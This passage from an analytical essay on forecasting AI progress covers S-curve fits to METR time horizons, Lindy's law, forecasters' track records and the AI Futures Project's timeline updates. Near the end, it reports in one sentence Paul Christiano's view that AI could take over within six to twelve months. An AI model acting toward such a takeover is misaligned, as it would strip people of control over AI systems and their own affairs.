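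The S-curve's average squared error was about a twelfth that of METR's exponential. But Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is unfair, because they fitted their curve to the horizons themselves and METR fitted its line to their logarithms. METR's method gives equal weight to a 10% error on any model. With Ge and colleagues' method, a 10% error on a model with a three-hour horizon counts 900 times as much as one on a model with a six-minute horizon, so a few recent models determined the shape of their curve.

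They also proposed a model that multiplies one S-curve for a model's basic ability by another for its ability to reason at length. They proved that a product of several staggered S-curves keeps growing roughly exponentially until the last one bends. This resembles Stine's account of vehicles, in which each new kind of engine took over as the last one levelled off. Their second curve was due to bend in June 2026, and their forecast diverged from METR's in early July. METR still found exponential gains in November, which counts against the model unless another breakthrough had arrived by then. The model is hard to refute because the researchers had allowed for new breakthroughs.

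### What a fit can show before the bend

A little algebra explains why the ceiling is so hard to find. Let E be the horizon that a pure exponential would predict. An S-curve that starts out the same way can be written as

horizon = E / (1 + E/L)

| Exponential forecast as a share of the ceiling | How far the S-curve falls below it |
|---|---|
| 1% | 1% |
| 10% | 9% |
| 50% | 33% |
| 100% (the bend) | 50% |

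At its bend, an S-curve is only one doubling behind an exponential, or about four months at the recent pace. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 spans a factor of 12, so a forecaster could pass the bend without knowing it or mistake noise for a bend.

Data from long before an S-curve bends can fit almost any ceiling. Raising the ceiling a hundredfold and moving the bend 6.6 doublings later barely changes the early part of the curve. METR gives this as a reason not to fit an S-curve, since small differences in the data can produce "wildly different asymptotes". A good exponential fit therefore shows that the newest models are still well below the ceiling, but not how far below.

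People therefore need some other source of information about the limit. Astral Codex Ten gives the example of epidemics. Someone who knows how fast a disease spreads and how many people can catch it can predict when cases will level off, even while they are growing exponentially. Without such knowledge, forecasters tend to expect trends to level off too soon. The United Nations kept predicting that falling birth rates would level off, but they kept falling. Official forecasts of solar power repeatedly assumed that growth was about to stop.

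### Lindy's law

Scott Alexander, who wrote that essay, falls back on Lindy's law, which he also used to estimate when a new paradigm might arrive. The law follows from assuming that we are seeing the trend at a random point in its life. Let f be the fraction of its life that has passed. If the trend is t years old, its whole life is t/f years. It will last more than s further years if t/f is greater than t + s, that is, if f is less than t/(t + s). Since f is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, the chance of that is also t/(t + s).

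Alexander illustrates the rule with a geyser that has a sign showing the time since it last erupted. If the sign shows ten minutes, the rule gives an 86% chance of an eruption within the next hour. If it shows 100,000 years, the chance is about one in 900 million.

He dates the current era of AI from 2019, which makes the trend seven years old. The chance that it ends within two years is 1 − 7/9, or 22%, and the median time remaining is seven years.

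Alexander also says that the trend should continue for another seven years "on average", which is true of the median but not of the mean. Adding up the chances of survival over the next S years gives

expected years within that period = t × ln(1 + S/t)

For a seven-year trend, the expected further duration is 19 years if we count only the next century and 35 if we count the next thousand years. It grows without limit as we count more years, so the mean is infinite. Someone who planned around the mean would be relying on a tiny chance that AI progress continues for millions of years.

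The starting date matters more than anything else in the calculation:

| Start of the trend | Age in 2026 | Chance of ending within two years | Median time left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024, when METR's horizons sped up | 2 years | 50% | 2 years |
| 2019, Alexander's choice | 7 years | 22% | 7 years |
| 2010, modern deep learning | 16 years | 11% | 16 years |
| 1956, the start of AI research | 70 years | 3% | 70 years |

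Alexander's own wording supports the first row. He says the median wait for a mysterious trend to change shape is the time since it last changed. The trend on METR's chart last changed in 2024, when it accelerated. The rule therefore gives even odds that the trend changes again by 2028, but it doesn't indicate whether progress will get faster or slower.

The assumption of a random moment is also doubtful. People began to argue about this trend only once it was steep enough to alarm them, and a steep trend might be close to its limit.

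Forecasters also know more than Lindy's rule assumes. Jones puts spending on data centres at about 2% of US GDP and doubling. If it doubled every year, it would exceed the whole of GDP in less than six years, so growth in spending must slow before the rule's median estimate of when the trend will end. AI's growing help with its own research works against a slowdown. Alexander offers the rule mainly as a challenge to people who predict a plateau without giving a cause, and it works well for that. Without a reason, nobody should be confident that the trend will stop next year, but the rule makes it nearly as hard to be confident that it will still be going in 2034.

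### Track records

Forecasters' past results are another way to judge their methods. Hadshar's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* describes the design of the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), a four-month contest the Forecasting Research Institute held in 2022. Its 169 participants were 89 experts and 80 superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions on shorter-term questions. They worked in teams, wrote out their reasons, and could win prizes for good ones. They stopped updating their forecasts on 31 October, a month before ChatGPT appeared.

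The superforecasters had given AI only a 2.3% chance of the gold-medal Olympiad score that it reached in 2025. A well-calibrated forecaster who gives 2.3% to many unrelated events will see about one in 43 of them happen, so a single miss proves little. The miss is more informative for comparing forecasters. Anyone who had given the medal even odds would have assigned it 22 times as much probability, and should gain credibility relative to the superforecasters by that factor.

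Their longer forecasts look slow too, though most can't be scored yet. The median superforecaster expected "advanced AI" in 2060, and the AI experts in 2046. The definition was fairly modest and included passing a two-hour Turing test with hostile questioners and learning one old video game within 100 hours of play. The superforecasters gave a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would agree by 2030 that AGI exists.

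The forecasters were not always consistent. In a survey after the contest, they gave a 3% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2100, but a 3.75% chance that it would do so before 2070. The second probability can't be higher than the first, because every year before 2070 is also before 2100. Small probabilities like these are probably rough impressions, and perhaps the 2.3% was too.

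Several of the teams' arguments appeared earlier in this history. Some thought the last part of the work might be the hardest, which is Bar-Hillel's point about the 80% fallacy. Others expected a shortage of training data or diminishing returns from larger models. Those who expected faster progress cited recent gains and the possibility that scaling could keep working. The Olympiad result went against those who expected slower progress, but it doesn't refute their arguments, because the last part may still be the hardest and lie beyond school mathematics.

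The best-known success on the other side is Daniel Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario of how AI would develop up to 2026. Williams judges that it has held up surprisingly well. Kokotajlo described what would happen year by year, which gave critics plenty to check. But many people wrote about the future of AI in 2021, and this scenario is famous partly because it did well.

A fairer test is his next scenario, *AI 2027*, because it was already famous when its predictions came due. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace, and they later raised this to about 75%. At 75%, a change predicted to take twelve months takes sixteen months. They were grading their own predictions, but they reported that they had been too optimistic about speed. Cotra underestimated the speed of progress. In January 2026 she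 expected the longest time horizon to reach about 24 hours by the end of the year, and within weeks a model had an estimated horizon of 12 hours.

None of these results says much about particular analogies. An outcome favours one analogy over another only if they gave it different probabilities:

new odds = old odds × (probability under the first / probability under the second)

Suppose that someone who compares AI to a pupil gave it a 60% chance of winning the Olympiad medal, and someone who compares it to a man in a tree gave it 40%. The medal multiplies the odds in favour of the pupil analogy by only 1.5. Dreyfus's modest conclusion is compatible with any medal, because a climber can keep getting higher. Few people who use these analogies ever gave a probability, so we usually can't calculate how much a result should change the odds. Kokotajlo's success is evidence for his judgement and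 for thinking through each year in turn, but much weaker evidence for any analogy he may have had in mind.

### Models with their assumptions written down

An explicit model, such as the one built by the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, replaces the analogy with equations, so critics can see which number caused an error. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) explains that the original version forecast when a company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. It did this by extending METR's trend to the time horizon this would require.

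This is the horse analogy with numbers for the steady trend and for the level at which one side overtakes the other. It shares the analogy's weakness, which is that nobody knows that level. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that Kokotajlo lowered his estimate of it from three years of human work, at an 80% success rate, to one year because Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him. At a doubling time of four months, that change alone moves the forecast more than six months earlier. By August the group preferred to extrapolate how much AI speeds up programmers, partly because it was unclear whether any time horizon would be long enough.

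Then METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, took this to mean that AI's help was making progress 1.7 times as fast. Three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4% chance of such a speedup by November. On 10 November they all moved their forecasts earlier. They now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. By this they mean that a company would choose AI researchers alone over the best human ones with no AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually everything before 2028.

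They reached the first date in several ways:

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend recent gains in research judgement in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend staff's own estimates of how much AI helps them | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's work that AI does | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growing benefit of each point on Epoch AI's index | July or December 2027 |
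| Run the full model and keep only the runs that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because most of these methods start from about a year of recent progress at one company, Anthropic. If that progress was unusually fast, their forecasts will all be too early.

The last row also depends on a small share of the full model's runs. The forecasters ran the model many times with different assumptions and threw out every run in which AI's help was too small in November, so at most a few per cent of the runs can have survived. When a model gives an event less than a 4% chance and the event happens, the model becomes less credible. Suppose we had been 90% sure of the model, and a rival would have given the event a 30% chance. The odds in the model's favour would fall from 9 to 1 to about 1.2 to 1, and our confidence would drop to about 55%. The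 surviving runs may match the evidence for the wrong reasons. Lifland and colleagues looked for the model's mistake but could not reach strong conclusions.

Other forecasters saw the same evidence and disagreed. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a discussion that Patel published in late November, the researcher Ege Erdil gave about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that would produce AI better than any human expert. His median for full automation was 2040. Patel had shortened his own timelines by then. Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He also reports that Paul Christiano now expects very rapid progress very soon and thinks AI could take over within six to twelve months. In 2018 Christiano argued that AI's usefulness would rise fairly smoothly, which is consistent with his current view because a smooth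 curve can be extremely steep.

Mowshowitz points out that small differences in acceleration lead to large differences in dates. Forecasters who agree about everything that has happened so far can therefore still predict dates that are years apart. Suppose a milestone was ten years away at the old pace, and progress is now twice as fast. If the pace stays there, the milestone is five years away. If the pace grows by half every year, it is 2.7 years away, and if the pace doubles every year, it is 2.2 years away.

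These forecasts will be tested soon. Erdil's 20% and the AI Futures Project's 35–65% describe roughly the same kind of AI. Taking the middle of the project's range, if that AI arrives before 2028, the project will have given the outcome at least 2.5 times the probability Erdil did. If it doesn't, Erdil will have given the outcome at least 1.6 times the probability the project did. Neither result would settle the matter, but the statement that AI is like a horse can't be tested even to this extent.

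### Speed, scale and direction

Williams thinks these disagreements are narrower than they sound. People who expect superintelligence soon claim that AI will automate most AI research within a few years, that this will quickly produce systems far more capable than any person, and that these systems will transform the world shortly afterwards. Each claim includes a direction of change, a speed and a scale. Williams, who leans towards the sceptics, argues that the sceptics' best arguments count only against the speed and the scale. Those arguments are reasons to expect slower feedback, more uneven abilities and a more gradual effect on the world, but not to expect AI to stop improving.

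This describes Narayanan well, since he expects AI to take over every task that people can specify and denies only that the change will be sudden. But it doesn't fit people who think language models lack something essential that nobody is close to finding, because they disagree about where the present path leads.

If Williams is right, much of the evidence that people quote against each other doesn't bear on their disagreement. Both sides expect next year's models to score higher than this year's, so a higher score favours neither. They disagree about how fast scores will rise and how soon the gains will appear in work that nobody can mark automatically. Williams adds that he knows of no decisive sceptical argument. He thinks sceptics must therefore accept that the people they consider crazy might be right, and that this possibility should weigh heavily in public decisions even if it isn't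 the most likely outcome.
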